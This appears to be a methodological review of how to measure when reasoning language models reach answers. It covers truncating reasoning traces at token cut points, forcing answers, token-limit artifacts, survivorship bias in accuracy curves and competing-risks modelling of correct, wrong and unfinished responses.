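OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. These don't specify a length, but lower effort generally gives shorter traces. For each question, Carlon and colleagues let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut a high-effort trace at the same number of tokens and forced an answer. Across two models, two test sets and both lower settings, the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the forced ones.

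That doesn't mean low effort produces better reasoning token for token. The comparison was made at the point where the low-effort run had finished reasoning, when the high-effort run might have been halfway through a calculation.

To separate the two explanations, Carlon and colleagues also compared all the runs at 512 tokens. The lower-effort runs were again more accurate, by 2.8 to 19.0 points. They then split each gap by whether one run, both runs or neither had finished the question. Questions that only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to its lead, the largest positive share in each of the eight comparisons. Questions that neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to +3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences on these questions was distinguishable from zero.

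At 512 tokens, lower effort was ahead mostly because more of its runs had already finished. High effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish. Anyone who claims that a setting makes a model decide earlier should therefore report how many runs had finished at each cut and compare the unfinished ones separately. That comparison also needs care, because the questions still unfinished under both settings are not a random sample.

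### Deadlines in seconds

Some uses of AI have real-time deadlines. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated an automated laboratory in which a model had to accept or reject a sample before the next step was due. The reward was 1 for accepting a good sample, −1 for accepting a bad one and 0 for rejecting either, minus a tiny penalty in every case for removing the sample. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample. They ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in a fast mode, which answers directly, and in a thinking mode, which can reason first.

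On 600 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline, thinking earned only 0.005 more per decision than fast mode. With 60 seconds, it earned 0.123 more. At the short deadline, 98.8% of fast answers arrived in time, but only 54.5% of thinking answers did. The same test on Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode already made good decisions, didn't detect a larger advantage for thinking at the longer deadline.

These results don't measure availability, because nobody forced an answer from the unfinished reasoning. A model that had almost solved the problem at 2.1 seconds got no more credit than one that had barely begun. The prompt also stated the time limit, and the model wrote a new answer for each deadline, so the advantage could have grown because the answers changed as well as because fewer were late.

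Barazandeh and colleagues separated these effects with 1,200 new decisions. They collected every answer under a prompt that allowed 60 seconds, recorded when it arrived, and applied the shorter deadlines afterwards, much as a researcher cuts a finished trace. With a 2.1-second deadline, the on-time answers from the thinking condition were worth an average of 0.051 more than rejecting the sample, compared with 0.251 for the late ones. Of the on-time answers, 96.1% had no thinking tokens, so the deadline mostly kept answers the model had given without reasoning.

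Measuring speed and quality separately and multiplying them would therefore be a mistake. About 45% of thinking answers were on time, and the average thinking answer was worth 0.161. Multiplying these gives an expected value of 0.073 per decision, but the answers that arrived in time delivered only 0.023, because slower answers were worth more. This link may partly reflect which decisions were difficult, so it doesn't prove that thinking for longer improved any given answer.

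A later check compared prompts that stated the real deadline with prompts that allowed 60 seconds. For Haiku's thinking mode and the larger Claude Opus 5.5, the estimated change in delivered value was at most 0.02, although the uncertainty extends to 0.048. Together with the Qwen3-14B results, this suggests that current models adjust only weakly to a stated limit. But both studies used short questions with fixed options, and a model trained to keep to budgets might behave differently.

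How much a model can generate in a given number of seconds also depends on the equipment and how busy it is. In another experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, though the average answer was only about 5% longer in tokens. A time limit in seconds is therefore better suited to testing a whole system in use than to measuring availability.

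### Choosing the cut points

Hidden stops are the better default for most questions about when an answer becomes available, because they don't alter the reasoning that precedes them. Announced budgets show how the model performs when it has been warned. To measure the effect of the warning itself, a researcher can collect traces with and without it and cut both at the same places. Testing the number and the request for brevity separately also helps, since Carlon and colleagues found that the wording of the request mattered more than the number.

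The researcher then has to decide whether to place the cuts at fixed token counts or at fractions of each trace, such as a quarter and a half. With fractions, every trace contributes to every point on the curve. But the quarter mark is unknown until the trace ends, so the position of an early cut depends on how much the model writes later.

*Settle* reports that correct answers typically settled about a fifth of the way through a trace, but that fraction depends on both how quickly the model reached the answer and how much it wrote afterwards. If the correct answer first becomes available after 1,000 tokens, that is halfway through a trace that stops at 2,000 tokens, but only a quarter of the way through if the model goes on checking until 4,000. Fractions can describe how much of a finished trace came after the last change of answer, but they can't serve as a rule for stopping a model that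 is still reasoning. Any result given as a fraction should come with the token count.

A researcher who interrupts at fixed token counts must also decide how to space them. Kumar and colleagues doubled the lag each time, from 125 to 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 ms. Doubling covers a wide range while putting most of the measurements early, where accuracy usually changes fastest. Even spacing is better for finding when an answer changed. Zhou and colleagues cut every 512 tokens, which places a change within a 512-token stretch, whereas doubled spacing with cuts at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens only places it within a 2,048-token stretch.

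A model's trace is saved, so the researcher can begin with widely spaced cuts and then add closer ones around any change in the answer. This approach can miss an answer that changes and then changes back between two of the original cuts, so close, even spacing from the start is safer for a study of how often answers change.

Heitz's advice about deadlines also applies to choosing the range of cuts. A researcher can first run a sample of traces to the end to see how long they are, then place cuts from zero tokens (the no-reasoning baseline) to the point where few traces are still running. Later cuts add little. At 8,192 tokens, Carlon and colleagues had only 25 GPQA Diamond questions and 19 MMLU-Pro questions on which both the budgeted and the ordinary trace were unfinished. Heitz considers three deadlines enough to describe a speed-accuracy curve mathematically, and human experiments commonly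 use five to eight. With a model, dozens of cuts per trace are practical because forcing an answer takes only a few extra tokens.

A cut can fall at an exact token count or at the end of a sentence. An exact count may split a number, leaving "the total is 3" where the model was about to write 345, and this alone could make the forced answer wrong. Cutting at sentence ends avoids most such splits, but the model's text then partly determines when the cut happens. Sentences often end just after a result, so cutting only there may make answers look available more often than they would at an arbitrary point. Sentences also vary in length, and in a mathematical trace it isn't always obvious where one ends.

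A workable compromise is to set the token counts in advance and move each cut back to the nearest earlier sentence end, recording where it fell. Moving the cut forward would give the model extra text, which might contain the answer. On a sample of traces, the researcher can force answers at both the exact count and the adjusted cut. If the two resulting curves differ by more than the few tokens between the cuts could explain, the choice of boundary is affecting the result.

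## Cutting the trace and obtaining an answer

After choosing the cut points, the researcher copies the trace up to each one, closes the reasoning, adds a prompt and reads the answer. A mistake at any of these steps can hide an answer the model could have given, or give the model time to work out one it didn't yet have.

### Replaying the trace

The model has to receive the same tokens it wrote. Many programs store a trace as text and convert it back to tokens later, but this doesn't always restore the original sequence, because the same characters can be split in more than one way. A model might write "unlikely" as two tokens and get it back as one. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) compared sampled outputs with their reconverted versions. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, solved school-level word problems, 4.1% of its outputs had different tokens after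 reconversion, or 5.2% when the prompt used the model's chat format.

Converting text back into tokens can also move the cut. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, counted the tokens in 193 failed runs from their text. It found 4,096 tokens in 178 runs, 4,095 in three and 4,097 in another three. Those six had probably stopped at the same limit as the 178.

A one-token error rarely matters unless the token is a control marker. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that when such a marker is converted to text and tokenized again, it can be read as ordinary characters instead of the single reserved token. An end-of-thinking marker pasted in as text might therefore not end the reasoning.

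Carlon and colleagues avoided both problems by saving the token IDs. They joined the prompt, the first part of the reasoning and the closing text without converting the reasoning to text, and they excluded runs without saved tokens from their main estimates.

### Closing the reasoning

The simplest closing text is the end-of-thinking marker alone. Some researchers add a sentence before it to explain the stop, such as a statement that the user has limited time. The gpt-oss models write reasoning and answers in separate channels, so the closing text for them has to close the reasoning channel and open the answer channel.

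Even a correctly inserted marker doesn't always stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, ran four models on five test sets with two early-stopping methods, which insert the marker when the model's trial answers look confident or consistent. They counted how often the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking marker, a sign that it had kept reasoning after the first. The rate was zero when the models ended their reasoning themselves. With early stopping, the rate averaged over the test sets was under 3% for Qwen3-14B and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. It was 16% with one method and 28% with the other for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family, and 34% and 23%, respectively, for QwQ-32B.

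Long answers are a sign of the problem. On competition problems from 2024, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens in affected runs between the inserted marker and the last one it added. This text typically contained 22 uses of "Wait", a word these models often write when they recheck something. The text after the last marker had a median of 463 tokens and no "Wait".

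This hidden reasoning can raise the score. The same model got 91.9% right on 99 MATH-500 problems where it kept reasoning past the marker. Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the inserted marker, which made about four in five of these runs stop properly, and accuracy fell to 79.8%. The same change slightly raised accuracy on the other MATH-500 problems, so it probably didn't damage answers in general. Taking 91.9% as the availability at those cuts would therefore have overestimated it by at least 12 points.

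A similar problem arises with people, who need time to respond to a signal and usually take longer when it comes early. Suppose someone takes 350 ms to respond to a signal given 100 ms after the stimulus, but 200 ms to respond to one given after 1,000 ms. The answers then reflect up to 450 and 1,200 ms of processing. Psychologists therefore plot accuracy against the signal's lag plus the response delay.

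A model's response delay is everything it processes between the cut and the answer, and this too can be longest at early cuts. In one of Koh and colleagues' tests, second markers were rare when early stopping removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of runs when it removed more than nine-tenths. If the researcher uses a fixed prompt and reads the answer immediately, the delay is the same few tokens at every cut and hardly matters. If the model can write freely before answering, the researcher has to count the tokens it writes.

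Simple changes to the closing text help. For the 14-billion-parameter model and the first stopping method, inserting the marker twice cut the rate of further markers from 16.3% to 4.4%. A phrase announcing the answer, placed before the marker, cut it to 0.1%. An answer template straight after the marker cut it to 1.6% and shortened the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 136. Forbidding the model to write another marker only hid the problem, as answers grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell by about four points.

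### Prompting for the answer and reading it

A common prompt for mathematics, which Scalena and colleagues used, is "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the opening of the box in which these models usually write their answers. The wording can greatly affect accuracy. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's traces on 100 MATH-500 problems at 10% of their length and tried five prompts. Three gave 35 to 41% correct answers, but "Final answer:" gave 17% and a prompt for a bare number gave 5%.

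Zhou and colleagues found their own procedure less sensitive. Sampling the forced answer instead of taking the most probable tokens changed accuracy by only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. When the model also answered without the prompt, the two answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time, but in the remaining one in seven cases the prompt changed whether the answer was correct.

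Carlon and colleagues measured option probabilities on multiple-choice questions at the first position of the answer. For each letter, they added the probabilities of all its one-token spellings, such as A with and without a space before it. They also recorded the total probability on valid letters before rescaling the options to sum to 100%. If A has a probability of 3%, B has 1%, and nearly all the rest is on "Wait", rescaling gives A 75% even though the model was about to continue reasoning. Services that return only the most probable tokens may leave out some options.

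Longer answers can share a first token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 49 and 42 both begin with "4", so the probability of that token can't distinguish them. Scalena and colleagues measured confidence from the first token and found that about 9% of cases, on average, had this problem. They discarded every affected trace. But a trace can be affected only if at least one of its forced answers differed from its final answer, so traces that changed their answer more often tend to be the ones removed.

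A better solution is to score the whole answer, as *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does. The probability of 20 is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability of "0" after it. If "2" has a probability of 60%, and the model then writes "0" 90% of the time and stops otherwise, the answer 20 has a probability of 54% and the answer 2 has a probability of 6%. The paper also sets aside cases in which the valid answers with visible probabilities added up to less than 90%.

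Letting the model write a short answer avoids these calculations but needs a length limit and a program to extract the answer. Carlon and colleagues allowed 16 tokens and counted a missing letter as wrong. When they stopped ordinary Qwen3-14B runs on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens, accuracy was 59.1% with this method and 59.7% with option probabilities. Extraction programs need checking. Wang and Zhu found that theirs mishandled punctuation after the answer, and correcting it changed 90 grades.

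### When the token limit decides the result

A token limit on the original run can also produce a false result, as Jo (2026) found in *Committed Before Reasoning*. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Without thinking, the model recommended walking in 85 to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the system prompt. With thinking and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it recommended walking in 45 to 95%, which suggested that reasoning helped.

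Jo then read the 35 thinking runs that gave no recommendation and found that the token limit had cut off 31 of them mid-thought. These unfinished runs had lowered the rate of wrong answers without adding correct ones. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no run was cut off, and thinking runs recommended walking, the wrong answer, 85 to 100% of the time. Most of the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared, although nine of the ten correct recommendations in the final data still came from thinking runs.

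Runs that cluster at exactly the same length may have hit a token limit. The failed runs in *MamaReason* clustered at 4,096 tokens, and none had closed its reasoning. Researchers should report such runs as unfinished and check whether a higher limit changes the result.

### Forced answers against free continuations

Wang and Zhu (April 2026) report that free continuations often reach the right answer from points where forced answers fail. They tested two Qwen3 models, with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics, science and programming problems. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, forced an answer, and sampled eight free continuations. A problem counted as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were right.

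For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, the main text reports that 70% of problems were recoverable at the 10% cut, but only 34% of forced answers were right. The forced figure is 34 or 35% throughout the paper, but the figure for continuations varies. It is 75% in a table comparing test sets, 82% in a diagram of the method, and 80% in the 100-problem test of prompts. Some of these may be average accuracies instead of shares of problems that passed the threshold. The 70% may be a mistake, since it matches the table's entry for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

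According to the abstract, forcing failed in 42% of recoverable cases, but the paper reports 208 such failures, which is 42% of all 500 problems. If 70 to 75% of problems were recoverable, forcing failed on 55 to 59% of those. Either way, the gap between continuations and forced answers is large, at 36 to 48 percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 70 points, with 92% for continuations and 22% for forced answers.

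Wang and Zhu use free continuations to stop the main trace early. When enough continuations agree, the method returns the majority answer. Its most accurate version raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points and shortened the main trace by 70 to 78%. Running the continuations in parallel can therefore save time, but the method used three to five times as many tokens overall.

They explain the gap as a distortion caused by the forcing prompt, and describe it with the total-variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let F be the distribution of answers from free continuations at a cut, and G the distribution of forced answers. For any set of answers, F and G each give a probability that the answer falls in the set. The total-variation distance, d(F, G), is the largest difference between those two probabilities over all possible sets. One possible set contains only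 the right answer, so:

F(right answer) − G(right answer) ≤ d(F, G)

If continuations are right 80% of the time and forced answers 35%, the distance is at least 0.45.

This inequality holds for any two ways of getting an answer, so it can't show why they differ. A student given one minute would also produce a different distribution of answers than if given an hour, even with identical exam wording. Wang and Zhu predict that the gap will shrink as the cut moves later, and it does, but it would also shrink if unfinished calculation were the cause. Their test of prompts is better evidence for distortion, because accuracy changed with the wording while the reasoning stayed the same.

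The published bounds also call for caution because the inequality applies to probabilities, not to the share of problems that pass a threshold. If exactly six of eight continuations were right on every problem, all the problems would pass, though average accuracy would be 75%. If forced answers were also right on 75% of problems, the reported gap would be 25 points despite equal accuracy. For Qwen3-32B at the 10% cut, the paper gives a bound of 0.54, which is larger than the gap in every pair of percentages above.

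Poor prompting probably explains part of the gap. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B's forced answers were right only 19% of the time at the 10% cut, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Using option probabilities, Carlon and colleagues got 38.9% accuracy from the same model before it wrote any reasoning. When forced answers are less accurate than the no-reasoning baseline, the researcher should suspect the interruption or the prompt before concluding that the model lacks the information.

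Other failures look more like interrupted calculations. One problem defined f(x) as 2 to the power x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The right answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the result of the second of the four applications of f.

### Does the model already know the answer?

Wang and Zhu claim in their subtitle that models know the answer before they can say it. But a free continuation lets the model keep reasoning, so a correct ending may show only that the model usually solves the problem. In their test of continuation lengths, Qwen3-32B's continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 tokens the cut had removed. Psychologists plot accuracy against the time of the interruption plus the response delay. Plotted that way, with tokens as the measure of time, these results would fall at about 105% of the original trace, not at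 10%.

Two more results fit this simpler explanation. In a test on 50 problems, continuations from the first 2% of the trace, roughly 60 tokens, were right about 90% of the time. Forced answers rose from 32% correct at that point to 91% halfway through. In another test, replacing 30% of the tokens before a cut at 10% of the trace with random ones lowered continuation accuracy only from 97.5% to 94.8%. The model may not have needed the early reasoning, since it could start again, although Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer was deeply embedded in it.

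Free continuations help much less when the model tends to get the question wrong. Carlon and colleagues cut Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer and forced the model to answer. Across the cuts and test sets, 20.0–30.1% of these forced answers were right. Letting the model reason at length after the cut raised this only to 26.5–38.2%.

To find out what the early reasoning contributed, the researcher needs continuations from an empty trace, with the same total token limit, sampling settings and scoring, and has to compare the results for each problem. An accurate forecast doesn't change in a predictable direction, so average accuracy should be about the same from any fixed cut, including zero, provided that nobody selected the problems by how their traces ended. If all eight continuations from an empty trace succeed, the researcher can't tell from another eight successes at the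 10% cut what the first 10% contributed. If two succeed from the empty trace and eight from the cut, the first 10% probably helped.

Even then, the reasoning might contain a good method rather than the answer. The researcher could distinguish the two by limiting how much more the model may write. A response within 20 tokens is much better evidence that the answer was already available than one that needs another 2,000.

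Wang and Zhu ran a baseline without earlier reasoning. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B had solved, the baseline scored 87.6%, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the 10% cut and 94.0% for those from the halfway point. But the baseline figure is the accuracy of a majority vote among eight complete runs, while the others are averages over single continuations. Selecting problems the model had solved may also favour later cuts. Over all 500 problems, the majority vote scored 71.8%, ten points below a single ordinary run. Voting normally improves accuracy, so a token limit or scoring error may have lowered the baseline score. At face value, the 1.4-point difference between the baseline and the 10% cut suggests that the first tenth of the reasoning added little, which Wang and Zhu partly acknowledge.

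In their results, Qwen3-32B's continuation accuracy fell from 81% at the halfway cut to 68% at the 90% cut, and they suggest that late reasoning can disturb a correct answer. But they appear to have limited each continuation to twice the length of the remaining reasoning. For an average trace, that leaves fewer than 600 tokens at the 90% cut, so some continuations may have run out of tokens before answering.

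### Testing the readout

The easiest control is to force an answer at the end of a complete trace and compare it with the model's own answer. Carlon and colleagues found that the two matched in 98.3 to 100% of cases, depending on the model, test set and prompt. This shows that their closing text and scoring worked on finished reasoning, but it can't rule out problems caused by interrupting a calculation.

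A second control replaces the reasoning before the cut with other text of the same length. Carlon and colleagues did this on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and averaged over several cut points:

| Text before the forced answer | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning | 39% | 52% |
| The same tokens in random order | 33% | 43% |
| Random tokens | 31% | 39% |
| Reasoning from another question | 21% | 34% |

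Replacing the trace with another question's reasoning lowered scores by about 18 points for both models, so the forced answers depended on what the trace contained. But this drop overstates how much the original reasoning helped, because coherent reasoning about the wrong question can mislead the model. Random tokens lowered scores less, and shuffled tokens may still have included useful words or even the answer. Forcing answers to the same questions with an empty trace would measure the benefit more cleanly.

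Carlon and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an early answer. They made up 96 four-option questions that contained no clues, and wrote artificial traces that stated the answer either at the start or only after 64 tokens. When the traces were cut at 64 tokens, accuracy was 100% if the answer came at the start and 25% if it came later. At 512 tokens, accuracy was 100% for both. The test confirms that the method can find an answer written in the trace, but not that it can find one the model hasn't written yet.

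### A checklist

- Save the token numbers of every trace and rebuild each cut from them. Inspect some rebuilt inputs to confirm that the end marker is a real control token.
- Publish the exact closing text and answer prompt, and repeat part of the experiment with different wording.
- Record how many tokens the model processes between the cut and its answer. Look for second end markers and unusually long answers.
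- When reading option probabilities, report the total on valid options. Score answers of several tokens as a whole.
- Count missing or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
- Report how many traces and continuations reached the token limit, and rerun some with a higher one.
- Force answers at the end of complete traces and compare them with the models' own answers.
- Force answers from an empty trace and from another question's reasoning.
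- For free continuations, report their lengths and compare them, problem by problem, with continuations from an empty trace.

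## Accounting for traces that finish before the cut

A trace that ends after 1,000 tokens cannot be interrupted at 2,000, so at each cut point the researcher can force answers only from traces that are still unfinished. The simplest speed-accuracy curve averages over only those traces, which can make further reasoning look harmful when it isn't.

Many studies report that accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then falls. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as an inverted U and links the fall to "overthinking", in which extra reasoning makes answers worse. The questions that produce long traces also differ from those that produce short ones, and that difference alone can make accuracy fall.

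### How accuracy can fall when no answer changes

Suppose a researcher forces answers from four traces, A to D, at 1,000 tokens. A, B and C are right and D is wrong, so accuracy is 75%. A and B are on easy questions, and both finish before 2,000 tokens with the same answers. At 2,000 tokens, C is still right and D is still wrong. Accuracy among the traces still running is now 50%, although no answer has changed.

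Sorting questions by difficulty doesn't fully solve this, because traces on the same question also differ. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each response with the lengths of correct responses to the same question. On questions the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and dropped for much longer or shorter responses. So the last traces to finish on a single question may be wrong more often than the rest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to fix it.

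Probes are open to the same bias. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would solve a mathematics problem. The number of traces available fell from 1,500 after four tokens to 566 after 512. The probes' overall accuracy also fell, but it stayed nearly constant within the easy half of the problems and within the hard half. David concludes that overall accuracy fell because the easy problems had dropped out, not because the signal had faded. However, the model could write only 512 tokens, so the 566 remaining traces had reached the limit. If unfinished traces counted as wrong, the probes may partly have predicted whether the model would finish in time.

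### Separating changed answers from a changed group

The remedy is to compare the same traces at both cuts. Let M(T) be accuracy among survivors at an earlier cut T, and M(U) accuracy among survivors at a later cut U. Let R be the accuracy at T of only those traces that last until U. Adding and subtracting R gives the decomposition that Zhou and colleagues use:

M(U) − M(T) = [M(U) − R] + [R − M(T)]

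The first bracket follows one group of traces from T to U. It equals the share that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The second bracket compares two groups at the same moment, so it measures only the effect of traces leaving. In the example with four traces, M(T) is 75% and both R and M(U) are 50%, so the first bracket is zero and the second is −25 points.

Real traces usually show both effects. When Zhou and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on the harder MATH-500 problems, 125 traces were still running at 3,584 tokens, and 67 of them (53.6%) gave a correct forced answer. By 4,096 tokens, 28 had finished. The published percentages imply that 43 of the remaining 97 were correct at the earlier cut and 45 at the later one, so accuracy among those traces rose by 2.1 points. But 24 of the 28 that finished had already been correct at the earlier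 cut, and removing them lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, so the curve fell by 7.2 points overall.

Zhou and colleagues split each of the four 512-token intervals between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens in this way and added up the parts:

| Model | Survivor accuracy at 2,048 tokens | Survivor accuracy at 4,096 tokens | Change within the same traces | Change in composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.7% (270 traces) | 48.3% (151 traces) | +8.5 points | −16.8 points |
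| 7B | 50.8% (197 traces) | 46.4% (97 traces) | +20.0 points | −24.4 points |

The 95% intervals for the changes within traces run from 2.1 to 14.5 points for the 1.5B model and from 12.6 to 27.9 for the 7B model. Unfinished traces were improving overall while the curve fell. The two rows aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the 7B model was tested only on level 4 and 5 problems, while the 1.5B model was also tested on level 3.

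However, no single group of traces gained 20 points, because each interval covers only the traces that lasted to its end. A trace that corrected its answer at 2,500 tokens and finished at 3,000 adds to the gain in the first interval but is not counted in later ones. A single comparison between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens would leave out that correction, so anyone reporting such a sum should state the spacing of the cuts.

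A positive total can also include losses, because the models sometimes abandon correct answers. In one interval, from 1,536 to 2,048 tokens, the 7B model's surviving traces lost a net 2.5 points, or about five answers out of 197. This drop may be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis in eleven settings, covering six models, several numerical precisions and a second test set of olympiad problems. In all eleven, the change within traces was again positive and the change in composition was negative. In one setting, survivor accuracy for Qwen3.5-2B rose by 7.1 points instead of falling, because the change in composition lowered it by only 1.7 points.

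The evidence is weakest for very long traces, where overthinking should matter most. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the 1.5B model's survivor accuracy fell by 28.6 points between 4,096 tokens and the limit. The changing mix of surviving traces accounted for −36.5 points, and the change within traces accounted for +7.9. The interval for the change within traces ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so these traces may have improved, stayed level or become slightly worse.

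A check that used no intermediate forced answers suggests that token limits also contribute to the downward slope. When Zhou and colleagues sorted traces by total length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points per 512 tokens for the 1.5B model and 8.6 for the 7B model. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 points, and the decline for the 7B model could be zero. Many of the longest traces had reached the token limit, so a plot of accuracy against length partly compares finished traces with unfinished ones.

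### Keeping every trace on the curve

Another solution is to keep every trace in the average. At each cut, Carlon and colleagues score the model's own answer if the trace has finished and a forced answer if it hasn't. They call the result terminal-aware accuracy. Because the same traces count at every cut, changes in accuracy between cuts can't come from changes in which traces are included.

The choice of curve can reverse the conclusion. These are Carlon and colleagues' results for gpt-oss-20b on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with a row for finished traces worked out from the others:

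| | No reasoning | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces still unfinished | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy among survivors | 43.4% | 35.5% | 24.0% |
| Accuracy among finished traces | none finished | about 83% | about 76% |
| Accuracy over all traces | 43.4% | 64.1% | 71.1% |

Between 512 and 2,048 tokens, accuracy falls among both the survivors and the finished traces but rises overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because 150 traces moved from the survivors, where accuracy is low, to the finished group, where it is high. Of the 200 traces unfinished at 512 tokens, 71 had correct answers at that point and about 106 did by 2,048. Someone who saw only the survivor row would conclude that reasoning was making the answers worse.

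The curve over all traces shows how accurate the model would be if every run had to produce an answer by a given cut, which is what matters for a system with a deadline. A higher curve doesn't necessarily mean better unfinished reasoning, because a model can score higher just by finishing sooner, as gpt-oss did at lower reasoning effort.

The curve also mixes two ways of obtaining an answer. When a trace finishes, the model's own answer replaces the forced one. If the forcing prompt suppresses answers the model could have given, this switch will look like a benefit of reasoning. The curve also can't change much once most traces have finished. With 10% of gpt-oss-20b's traces unfinished at 2,048 tokens, later reasoning could change overall accuracy by at most 10 points. A flat end to the curve is therefore poor evidence that reasoning has stopped mattering for the hardest questions.

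If an unfinished run is useless in practice, researchers can count only correct answers from traces that finished in time. By 2,048 tokens, 58.0% of Qwen3-14B's ordinary MMLU-Pro runs had finished with a correct answer. Accuracy over all traces was 72.1%, and the 14-point difference comes from correct forced answers on unfinished runs. Researchers can see from a saved trace whether the model had finished, but psychologists have to estimate how many of their participants' answers came from finished decisions rather than guesses.

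### Right, wrong or unfinished

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, dispense with forced answers and follow three outcomes. At any token budget, a response has finished correctly, finished wrongly or not finished. If C, W and N are the probabilities of these outcomes, then at every budget:

C + W + N = 1

Their model, CRATER, uses ideas from the statistics of competing risks, in which one event can prevent another. For example, a patient who dies can't later need a hip implant replaced. Similarly, a response that has finished with a wrong answer can't later finish with the right one.

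Counting correct, wrong and unfinished responses separately prevents a common mistake in comparing models, which is to treat them as equally good because their finished responses are equally accurate. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Gemma4-31B finished 97.3% of its responses correctly and 2.4% wrongly, and left 0.3% unfinished. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B were 88.2%, 2.1% and 9.7%. Gemma's rate of correct answers within the limit is therefore about nine percentage points higher, but accuracy among finished responses, C / (C + W), is nearly the same for both models, at 97.6% for Gemma and 97.7% for Qwen.

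A second mistake is to treat wrong finishes as censored when estimating how many responses finish correctly. Statisticians call an observation censored if it stops before the event of interest. A response that reaches the token limit is censored, because nobody knows how it would have ended. The Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates how many subjects have had an event by a given time, removes censored cases and assumes that they would have gone on like the cases still under observation. Treating wrong finishes this way assumes that they could still have finished correctly, when they had already ended.

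Censoring traces that finish with a wrong answer inflates the estimated rate of correct completion. Suppose that, of ten traces, four finish with a wrong answer by 1,000 tokens, three finish correctly between 1,000 and 2,000, and three are still unfinished at 2,000. The rate of correct completion by 2,000 tokens is 30%. If the researcher censors the four wrong finishes, three of the remaining six traces finish correctly, so the estimate rises to 50%. This amounts to assuming that half of the four wrong traces would have gone on to finish correctly. Estimating wrong completion the same way gives 40%, and with the 30% still unfinished, the three outcomes add up to 120%.

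The size of the error depends on how many cases the competing event removes. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* (Ranstam, Kärrholm and colleagues, 2011) gives figures for 84,843 hip replacements in Denmark. Five years after surgery, when 11.4% of the patients had died, censoring the deaths gave an implant failure rate of 4.3% instead of 4.1%. At ten years, with 18.4% dead, it gave 8.5% instead of 7.2%. For a language model, the error will be largest when many traces finish early with wrong answers.

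The higher estimate has a use in medicine. Ranstam and colleagues note that a patient considering surgery may want to know how likely the implant is to fail during their lifetime. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that people have interpreted such estimates as the risk in an ideal world where the other events don't exist. For a language model, that would be a world where it never finishes with a wrong answer and where the questions it now gets wrong are no harder than the rest. An estimate for that world seems unlikely to inform any decision.

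If every trace has the same token limit, the researcher can avoid this error without special statistics by counting how many traces are in each state at each cut. A model such as CRATER is useful for predicting the outcome on new questions.

### How well CRATER predicts

Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses from each of ten language models to each of 2,787 competition mathematics questions. They fitted CRATER to 1,400 of the questions and tested it on the other 1,387. CRATER uses the question's text and the model's identity to estimate, at each token count, the rates at which unfinished responses finish correctly and incorrectly.

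The predictions' score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, averaged over all budgets, so lower is better. CRATER scored 0.0910. Removing information about the question raised the score more (to 0.0973) than holding the rates constant over time did (to 0.0939), and doing both raised it to 0.0996.

A second test used CRATER to choose a model and a token limit for each question. Compared with always using Gemma4-31B, this cut costs by 53% under hypothetical prices, and the share of correct completions fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. A simpler method based on similar questions saved 44% with almost the same accuracy. Most of CRATER's choices kept the full 4,096-token limit, so the saving is weak evidence of the value of predicting when a response will finish.

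CRATER's probabilities implied an average 90.1% chance that at least one of ten attempts would finish correctly within 512 tokens, but the observed figure was 51.4%. Part of the gap arises because the chance of success varies more between questions than the predictions allow. If every question has a 20% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. If the model instead always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the others, that figure is only 20%. A further adjustment for such differences lowered the prediction to 52.1%.

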